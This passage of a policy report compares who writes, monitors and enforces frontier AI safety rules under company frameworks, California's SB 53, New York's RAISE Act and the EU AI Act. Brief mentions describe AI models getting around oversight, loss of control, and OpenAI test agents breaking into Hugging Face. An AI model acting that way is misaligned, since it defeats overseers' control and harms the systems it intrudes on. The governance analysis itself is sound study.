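# Who writes, monitors and enforces safety rules for frontier AI: a comparison of regimes

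## The three jobs, the names for their mixtures, and the regimes compared

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the handful of other companies that train them are usually called frontier developers. Governments worry mainly about misuse and loss of control. Misuse is a concern because a model might help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Loss of control means that the people who built or run a model can no longer direct or stop it.

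Until 2025 the safeguards against these dangers were mostly public promises that developers could withdraw. The European Union's AI Act began to bind developers in August 2025, and California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The UK instead set up a government body to test frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

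In all of these places, it is hard to say who regulates frontier AI without looking at one job at a time. In California, the developer writes the safety document that it must then follow, a state emergency office receives reports of incidents, and the developer risks a fine if it breaks its own commitments. Regulation there is split between the company and the state.

### Three jobs

The division comes from Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin's *The Government of Risk* (2001), which they wrote to explain why regulators treat different dangers so differently. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), they were interested in regulation in practice as well as on paper, so they looked at three components of control: standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour modification.

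The three jobs follow from viewing a regulatory regime as a control system, as Hood and his collaborators did, according to Risk&Regulation (2006), a London School of Economics magazine. A thermostat is an everyday example. It needs a target temperature to define what counts as too cold, a thermometer to detect it, and a switch to turn the boiler on. Safety rules work the same way. For example, a rule that a developer must protect its model from thieves has little effect if nobody ever checks the developer's security.

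For frontier AI the three components become three jobs:

- **Rule-writing** is deciding what developers must do, including what level of risk is acceptable.
- **Monitoring** is gathering the information that shows whether they do it.
- **Enforcement** is making them comply, by penalties, orders, market restrictions or softer pressure.

The softer pressure counts as enforcement because behaviour modification includes more than punishment. A customer who drops a supplier after a safety scandal can change that supplier's behaviour without going to court. If the definition excluded such pressure, it would rule out any enforcement in the voluntary period before anyone had looked at the evidence.

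Political scientists often divide the process into more parts. Thomann's *The Notions of Regulation and Self-Regulation in Political Science* (2017) lists five phases: agenda-setting and decision-making, adoption and implementation, monitoring of compliance, enforcement, and evaluation and review. The list draws on Hood and colleagues and on Abbott and Snidal's *The Governance Triangle* (2009), among others. Most of these phases fit into the three jobs without much loss. Setting the agenda, making the decision, and later reviewing and changing the rules are all part of writing them.

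Implementation is hard to classify. Much of it is ordinary work inside the firm, such as running tests and securing servers. But if a statute requires only that a developer have a safety policy, the developer's staff decide what the rule will demand of them as they implement it. This is a form of rule-writing, and it matters a great deal for frontier AI.

Different bodies can write, monitor and enforce the same rule. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012), the law professor Cary Coglianese breaks any regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and the consequences of disobeying. He notes that the body that makes a rule usually enforces it too, but doesn't have to. On this account, self-regulation differs from other regulation only in who the regulator is, so an industry body can write rules as rigid as a government ministry's.

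In Coglianese's account, a regulator can order a firm to take a particular step (install ventilation), reach a result (keep a contaminant below some concentration), disclose information, or plan. An order to plan requires the firm to work out its own internal rules for dealing with a problem. This gives the firm the most discretion, since it chooses both the actions and the objectives.

American finance offers an old example of the jobs coming apart. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe how the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected its own members for breaches of rules that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had made. In 1968 the association inspected 45 percent of its members. The Commission's own inspectors, a year later, got to 5.5 percent of the dealers who were not members. So the state wrote the rules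 and the industry did most of the looking. (Coverage is not rigour, of course. A friendly inspector can visit everybody.)

Whether the voluntary period counts as regulation depends on the definition. Thomann distinguishes three: authoritative rules that the state makes and polices, broader steering in which the state delegates much of the work, and all mechanisms of social control, whatever their source. A company's unenforceable promise is not regulation in the narrowest sense. Comparing such promises with the EU AI Act to see which job each regime does better requires the widest definition.

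### Five names for who does what

Writers on regulation have names for the common ways of sharing out the jobs. The table gives a working definition of five of them.

| Type | Rule-writing | Monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The firm or its industry | The firm or its industry | The firm or its industry |
| Enforced self-regulation | The firm drafts, the state approves | The firm's own compliance group, which the state audits | The firm disciplines its staff; the state punishes breaches |
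| Co-regulation | The state and private parties together, under a legal mandate | Shared | Shared, with state powers in reserve |
| Meta-regulation | The firm, because the state requires it to have rules | The firm; the state checks whether the firm's system works | The firm first; the state if the system fails |
| Direct state regulation | A public authority | A public authority | A public authority |

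Few real regimes will match one row in every column. Sinclair (1997), in *Self-Regulation Versus Command and Control?*, made this argument about environmental policy. Most policies fall somewhere between trusting industry and ordering it about, though people had long argued as if those were the only choices. Sinclair expected a combination of the two to work best in the vast majority of cases, and proposed "regulatory variables" that a policymaker can adjust separately, including how compulsory a scheme is, how much flexibility it leaves and how much say industry has in its design. These variables describe how tightly a scheme binds firms. Who writes, monitors and enforces the rules is a separate matter, because a fully compulsory scheme can still leave nearly all the rule-writing to the firm.

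The bigger nuisance is that scholars do not agree on the names.

*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) applies the term "self-regulation" to everything from private arrangements with no legal rules behind them to delegated rules that the state enforces, which would cover most of the table. *Disentangling governance* (Steurer, 2013) separates a single firm that regulates itself from an industry that does so through its association, since the two work differently. The distinction matters for AI because one company's promise binds that company but not its competitors.

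Definitions of co-regulation differ on the role of law. For Ayres and Braithwaite, the word usually means self-regulation by an industry association with some government oversight or ratification. Their example is a supermarket checkout code that Australian retailers negotiated with the country's Trade Practices Commission and consumer groups. Under the code, a shopper whom the scanner overcharges gets the item free. In 2003, EU institutions agreed on a different definition, which Steurer quotes and criticises. It requires a legislative act that entrusts its objectives to non-state parties. The checkout code would seem to fail that test, because the retailers accepted it as a step away from legislation. The table follows the EU definition in requiring a legal mandate.

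"Meta-regulation" is the term used least consistently. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese 2020) defines it as deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations, which doesn't require the state to approve those regulations. *What is meta-regulation?*, an introduction to a book on the subject, says the best-known version does include approval, with the business developing its own rules and submitting them to the regulator. But Ayres and Braithwaite call that "enforced self-regulation", and use "metaregulatory" to describe their general theory of how regulators should respond to industry. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson 2010) treats meta-regulation and self-regulation as separate alternatives to command-and-control regulation, and half of what Ogus calls "self-regulation" falls under its "meta-regulation".

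State approval most clearly distinguishes enforced self-regulation from meta-regulation. Under enforced self-regulation, the state must approve a firm's rules before they take effect. Under meta-regulation, the state only requires the firm to have rules and monitors how well the firm applies them.

### Enforced self-regulation, step by step

Several AI laws now resemble enforced self-regulation, in that a developer writes its own safety document and the state can punish the developer for departing from it. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set out the model in 1982, ten years before his book with Ayres. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) starts from the problem that governments cannot afford enough inspectors, and the ones they have know less about a company than its own staff do. One American drug maker, for example, sent three inspectors to its Australian subsidiary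 twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance.

But a company that is better able to police itself is not necessarily more willing to. Braithwaite argued that a company left alone will stop the violations that cost it money and some that cost it nothing, but will commonly ignore advice that would hurt it beyond the short term. The model is meant to keep the company's knowledge while outsiders supply the will it lacks.

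The government compels each company to write a set of rules for its own circumstances. Braithwaite gives the example of accounting, where many countries' laws require "true and fair" accounts. The phrase is so vague that a company on trial can always find an eminent accountant to defend what it did. A detailed national rulebook would be no better, since it would have to suit banks, manufacturers and backyard businesses alike. Rules for a single company can be short and specific, and a court can tell when the company has broken them.

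The regulator approves the draft or sends it back as too weak. Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment at this stage. The legislature sets a minimum standard, and Braithwaite suggests several ways to make it specific. For coal mines, the legislature could forbid the agency to approve any company's rules unless they promise better safety than the existing statute, or tell the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a given year. Ayres and Braithwaite later added a variant in which a firm that writes no rules falls under standard ones, which the state may deliberately make unpleasant to encourage firms to write their own.

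An internal compliance group then does most of the monitoring. Government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough, and they inspect a firm directly only if it is too small to have such a group or if they want to keep the group vigilant. The group's routine reports stay inside the company, but if managers overrule the group, the compliance director must tell the agency and commits a crime by not doing so.

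Braithwaite considered the secrecy a serious problem. The US Food and Drug Administration had faced it a few years earlier, when it required drug-testing laboratories to set up internal quality units. Companies objected that a unit whose reports went to the government would stop being frank with management, and the agency agreed not to request the findings routinely, even though they might record lawbreaking. Braithwaite defended the arrangement, arguing that most of the offences would otherwise never come to light and that inspectors who discovered one independently could still prosecute.

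Finally, the state punishes a company for breaking its own approved rules, which is an offence even if the breach causes no harm. The arrangement is called "enforced" because the state makes the firm regulate itself and can also enforce the rules the firm wrote. In 1979, an American appeals court upheld penalties against Chrysler for building cars that departed from the specifications in its emissions certificate, although Chrysler argued that the cars still met the federal limits.

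A state can adopt some of these steps and leave out others. Ayres and Braithwaite describe the firm as taking over the work of a legislator, an executive and a judge, and stress that a state can hand it one of these roles without the rest. A chapter in *Regulatory Theory* points out that even in the full version the state keeps a central part in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement, a part that the term "self-regulation" understates.

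American coal mining, as the law stood in 1982, followed most of the model. Roof falls were the leading cause of fatal mine accidents, and federal regulations let each operator submit its own roof-support plan to the Mine Safety and Health Administration. The regulations set criteria for seven kinds of roof support, but an operator could use its own method if it convinced the agency's district manager that miners would be no less safe. Designated miners examined the workings before every shift and recorded any hazards they found. At the Vanhoose Coal Company, an official failed to follow the approved plan, and a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. The official was sentenced to sixty days in prison. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had ratified.

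Monitoring was the weak point. The miners who checked each shift looked quickly for serious dangers, and nobody expected them to audit whether the company followed its plan. Braithwaite found no industry that used the whole model. Some had private rules with public punishment and others had internal inspectors under public supervision, but none combined the two in one comprehensive scheme.

Another of Braithwaite's cases has no approval step. Under the Clean Water Act, companies that handled oil had to write plans for preventing spills, and an engineer had to certify each plan. The federal environmental agency read a plan only if there was a spill, but a company that departed from its plan faced a penalty of $5,000 a day. California's SB 53 is closer to this than to the mine rules, since no agency has to approve a developer's safety document before it binds. How much is lost without approval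 depends on what an agency could have added. A district manager could compare an unusual roof plan with seven familiar techniques, but an official judging a plan for keeping an AI model under control would have much less to compare it with.

### The regimes

Two terms come up in nearly every AI regime. The first is the **safety framework**, a developer's own document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It is called a "frontier AI framework" in the state laws and a "safety and security framework" in the EU's code of practice. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, it typically covers risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and security. Under the EU code, it must also explain how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable and who inside the company is responsible for what,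 according to a guide to the four laws by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Requiring a safety framework is a planning command in Coglianese's sense, because the state tells the developer to have a plan and leaves much of the rule-writing to the company.

The other term is **FLOP**, short for floating-point operation, which is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Lawmakers use the total number of operations in training as a rough measure of how powerful a model is likely to be. CSIS spells the abbreviation out as operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip, but the legal thresholds count all the operations in training, however long it takes. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in about twelve days,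 and the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws in about four months.

| Regime | Legal basis | Start | Who is covered | Risks in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary period | None; public promises such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul commitments: May 2024 | The 20 companies that signed at Seoul | Severe risks, as each company defines them |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | EU legislation; following the code is one way to comply | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and deployed in the EU, with exceptions in both directions | "Significant impact" through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
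| California SB 53 | State statute | 1 January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP; for most duties, also more than $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through the same classes of weapon; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft by an AI acting autonomously; loss of control |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | 1 January 2027 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
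| Illinois SB 315 | State statute | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; a government institute (AISI) tests models | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | No legal threshold | No statutory list |

The thresholds matter most for developers near them. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in Europe, the EU rules apply but none of the three state laws do. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds every compute threshold. In California, however, it has only the lighter duties, because the safety framework and most other obligations fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test spares small firms the paperwork, but it is somewhat inconsistent, since a dangerous model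 is no less dangerous when its developer has little revenue.

Compute is also an imperfect proxy for danger. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute, so a fixed threshold will tend to correspond to a different level of capability than it did when legislators chose it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

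The lists of risks in the four laws overlap heavily, and all include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the EU code lists harmful manipulation. The state laws name certain crimes that an AI system might commit autonomously, including murder and extortion. They also define catastrophe with numerical thresholds, while the EU uses a test of significant impact that leaves more to judgement. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and a wider range of harms than any of the American state laws.

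Some of these laws take effect in stages. From August 2025 to August 2026, developers had duties under the EU AI Act that the AI Office could not yet enforce. Illinois's law will be in force for a full year before its most distinctive feature, a yearly independent audit, applies to anyone. The state laws also face federal opposition. CSIS reports that an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a federal law that would override them.

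## Rules that developers write, and the US state laws that bind them

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output, so anyone who copies them has the model. The commitments did not specify how dangerous a model would have to be before a company should hold it back.

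Companies began to fill that gap with their own rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dates the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to 19 September 2023. That first version defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. It set up a team to run evaluations, forecast risks and report regularly to an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

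Governments took up the idea at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments encouraged companies to seek outside views, including from their home governments, but each company chose its own thresholds. Under the commitments, one developer could treat modest help to an amateur bomb-maker as intolerable while another waited for a model that rivals a weapons laboratory.

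### How SB 53 makes a company's text binding

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) keeps this division of labour and adds legal force. A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and testing models against them
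- applying safeguards when those tests call for them
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of using its own models internally, including a model that gets around oversight

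The developer sets its own thresholds. The statute's figures for deaths and damage only define which dangers the framework must address. They do not set an acceptable probability for such a disaster, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

The legislature itself specified what a developer must publish when it releases a model, when it must report an incident and how it must treat whistleblowers. It also banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Most of these rules concern information. A developer that makes every required disclosure on time and follows its own framework has complied, even if the framework's safeguards are weak.

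SB 53 deliberately requires less of developers than SB 1047, which the legislature passed a year earlier and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and the means to shut a model down before they began training it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the later bill dropped the shutdown requirement, the rules on training and a yearly outside audit. An analysis for the California Assembly called the new approach "very light-touch". In its findings, the legislature justified the bill on the grounds that the major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

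Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" now commits a violation, and the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty even if nobody was harmed. The Vanhoose mine official went to prison under a similar rule, but a federal agency had approved the mine's plan first.

### From a line in the statute to a locked server

For example, the statute requires the framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It does not specify which attackers the developer must be able to stop, whereas the EU code requires protection against at least insiders and non-state outsiders, as METR notes.

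So the company decides what its rules require. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic's policy set a security standard for models that could substantially help somebody make a biological weapon. The standard covered most attackers, such as criminal groups, but not a state that targeted the company specifically. Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders in a May 2025 revision, about a week before it released the first model to which it applied the standard.

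If a developer adopts something similar as its SB 53 framework and adds that two employees must approve any access to the weights, the second approval becomes a legal duty for that developer. It would break its framework if one engineer copied the weights to another server without a colleague's approval, even if nobody tried to steal them. Competitors whose frameworks don't require a second approval have no such duty.

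If the developer had promised only "appropriate access controls", the attorney general would have to persuade a court that one approval was inappropriate. Braithwaite saw the same problem in "true and fair" accounts. SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer such vague phrases, because a precise promise is easier to break. New York's law encourages more precision by requiring a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten topics, whereas a framework in California need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. It is still unsettled how much detail is enough.

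Which document is binding also matters. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU code. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance document for SB 53 in December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) still called its RSP a "voluntary framework".

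If a court treats only the compliance document as the statutory framework, a company can break a promise in its older, better-known policy without violating this part of SB 53. But the statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that the older policy counts too. A company that misled the public about following that policy might also violate the ban on false statements.

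### Who can change the rules

The developer can change its framework at any time, and SB 53 requires it to review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute sets no standard for the justification. It also does not require advance notice, so a company can weaken a safeguard before explaining why.

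The legislature can change the list of topics or add limits of its own. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year and recommend updates, which only the legislature can adopt. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general rewrite these definitions directly, but the final bill dropped that power. The state's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's. No California agency can order a developer to change its framework because it is too weak.

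New York has given an agency more discretion. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. It may also consider new reporting or publication requirements, and the act's examples include requiring developers to provide information about the aftermath of an incident and to send their frameworks to the office.

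Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, calls this rulemaking authority broad and contrasts it with California's law. It adds that DFS has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. That experience could help if the office decides to specify what a detailed account of model-weight security must contain.

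But the power probably doesn't extend to the most important question, which is how much risk is acceptable. The examples in the act all concern information, and a rule to implement the act must be based on something in it. The final text sets no maximum acceptable risk, so a developer could reasonably object if DFS tried to impose one. The act also doesn't require the office to approve a framework before it takes effect.

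The office is also new. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, a former compliance chief at an AI security company, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office will write rules under the act and recommend changes to it, and its first yearly report is due in January 2028.

### What New York took out

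New York nearly set its own limit. The version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by certain crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

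Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to replace much of it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the replacement in January, both chambers had passed it by 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement repealed the earlier text and set 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date.

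| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have over $500 million in annual revenue |
| State limit on deployment | No deployment that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None |
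| The developer's document | Must describe "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten topics |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Public summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Who can add requirements | The legislature | The legislature and, within the act's purposes, DFS |

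The maximum fines also fell by 90%, but removing the limit on deployment matters far more for rule-writing. A developer could set its danger threshold so high that no model it could build would reach it, publish that framework and follow it fully, then release a model that could help a small group make a nerve agent. Under the June 2025 text, the attorney general could have argued that the release was unreasonable even if the framework allowed it. Under the final text, the attorney general would need other grounds, such as a missing detail or a misleading statement.

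Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit. The word "unreasonable" would have left developers guessing how a court might later judge their tests, and there are few precedents for judging the safety of a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum seems to have overstated the ban's reach by describing it as strict liability, which normally means responsibility for harm however careful one was. A court asking whether a risk was unreasonable would have to consider the developer's precautions. Courts apply similar standards of care to doctors and engineers, but there they can usually look to professional custom, which AI developers have had only a few years to form.

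The final act shifts the problem of vagueness from the state to developers. The state no longer has to say what a reasonable risk is, but each developer still has to decide, and may use language as vague as the phrase that Hochul rejected. The DFS office could at least demand a fuller explanation.

### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

One objection to this arrangement is that a company can avoid breaking its own rules by weakening them when they become burdensome. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks since the start of 2025, and those revisions give some evidence of how far this happens.

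OpenAI's April 2025 revision tightened some rules and loosened others. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, where it had previously ruled out anything above medium. Some of that difference is only in the labels, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI loosened its rules more clearly by saying it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one, which makes the threshold depend partly on the least cautious company in the market.

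The same revision moved the risk of political manipulation from the framework to OpenAI's terms of service. Thirteen months later, OpenAI again covered harmful manipulation, this time in its Frontier Governance Framework. It probably did so because of the EU code, since California's law alone would have allowed OpenAI to leave this risk out.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is the clearest case for the objection. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that commitment, though it added a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. Anthropic attributed the removal to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

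SB 53 was already in force by then, but it would not have prevented the change. If the pause commitment had been part of Anthropic's binding framework and the company had continued training without adequate safeguards, the attorney general could have sued. Once Anthropic had deleted the commitment, the attorney general would have had no grounds to sue. The statute would have required Anthropic to publish the new text and a justification, and the company published both anyway. A made-up justification might count as a false statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but a company can lawfully justify a change by saying that its competitors are not stopping.

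OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the objection less. In August, the company said that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities. Around the same time, it was dealing with a break-in by its test agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, while it began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

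Despite the rewriting, the old threshold was still in place on 1 September, when OpenAI declared that Astra met it, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this requirement. If this requirement ends up in a binding document, OpenAI will have set itself a stricter rule than either state has.

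So the objection is right about the law and only partly right about behaviour. Nothing in SB 53 or the RAISE Act stops a developer from weakening a promise before it would have to keep it. Companies have also used their freedom to tighten, and OpenAI acted on a threshold that it could have changed first. (It may help that the threshold was public and a good many people were watching.)

Defenders of company-written rules reply that uniform state rules would soon be out of date. Recent events support them. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, more than eighteen months later. In roughly that time, Anthropic abandoned the central mechanism of its policy and reached version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026), and OpenAI trained a model that met a threshold it had written for a danger that seemed distant. If New York had written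 a particular cyberattack test into the statute in 2025, developers might now be spending time on a test that every new model fails or that no longer measures anything useful.

The reply is strong against detailed technical rules but much weaker against a general limit. A ban on unreasonable risk does not become outdated when tests improve, because a court can consider whatever tests exist at the time. The state can also put the general limit in a statute and let an agency update the details, which is roughly what the RAISE Act would have done if New York had kept the June 2025 ban and still added the DFS office. Leaving the limit to companies also has a drawback. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pause, and a common rule would have bound its competitors too.

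Publication is the other defence. A company that weakens its framework must do so publicly, where customers, employees and legislators can object. Anthropic faced such objections. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. They would have had much less basis for judging the change without a published text to compare with the old one.

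But the criticism came too late to influence the decision, since version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. In Braithwaite's model, citizens' groups could comment on a company's draft rules while the regulator could still send them back. Under the state laws, they get the finished text, possibly redacted and a month after the change. A developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Redactions are easiest to justify in passages about the security of model weights, so outsiders may find it hardest to notice when a developer weakens its commitments there.

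## Rules written under the EU AI Act

The EU's safety rules for frontier models come in four layers, each with a different author.

| Layer | Who writes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the AI Act | The European Parliament and the member states | Binding on every developer it covers |
| Code of practice | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | Voluntary; a signatory can use it to show that it meets the Act |
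| Safety framework | The developer | A signatory of the code commits to write one and carry it out |
| Harmonised standards | European standardisation organisations | Voluntary; following one creates a presumption that a developer complies |

### Four duties in the Act

Article 55 covers models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that any model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold belongs in this class, though its developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The text of the article, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the developer four duties:

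- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks it might create at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity

The article contains little else. It doesn't specify how much risk is too much or which attackers a developer must be able to stop, and it never mentions a safety framework. SB 53 at least lists the topics a framework must cover.

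The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the member states can block. In California, only the legislature can change the state's threshold.

Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the detail. The AI Office may invite developers and national authorities to help write a code, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". If a code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules instead. Those rules would have applied to every developer, including any that had not signed a code, which gave companies a reason to help shape one.

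### Drafting the code

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society organisations and others. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with Article 55. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists that chapter's chairs as Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Matthias Samwald. They worked with six vice-chairs.

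Writing the code took nine months, with three drafts before the final text. The chairs revised each draft after outsiders commented on it. For the last round, in spring 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offered a survey, working groups and separate workshops for model providers. Between the second and third drafts, the chairs refined the commitments and measures, which set out what a signatory has to do, but kept the code's objectives. Participants could therefore still argue about how a signatory should test a model or judge its risks, but the purpose was largely settled.

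The chairs could not settle every question themselves. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had written the text for about 5 to 15 companies at the front of the field. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, but only the Commission could act on that. They also wanted the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, because a voluntary code could not close the gaps in legal protection.

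The experts delivered the code on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Developers' duties began on 2 August, so companies had just over three weeks to read the final version and decide whether to sign.

### What the Commission's assessment means in law

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the code met the requirements of the Act, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, also found it adequate. Developers could then use the code to show that they meet their duties under Article 55.

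Following the code of practice gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. Only the standard creates a presumption of conformity, which requires the authorities to treat the developer as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Following the code is good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office could in principle still find that the developer has breached the Act.

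The Commission once had the power to go further. The original Article 56 let it approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply EU law, and give the code "general validity" across the EU. The European Union removed that power in July 2026. The amendment's preamble gives the reason that codes have "limited legal effect", so formal approval was not strictly necessary. It adds that developers should still be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (For this it cites Article 54(2), which is about developers' representatives in the EU. It almost certainly means Article 55(2).)

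In California, a company that breaks its own safety framework violates the statute by doing so. In the EU, a signatory that does the same has broken a commitment under a voluntary code, and the AI Office would still have to connect that failure to one of the duties in the Act. This should be easy in most serious cases, but it would be harder if the developer had promised much more than Article 55 requires.

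### What signing changes

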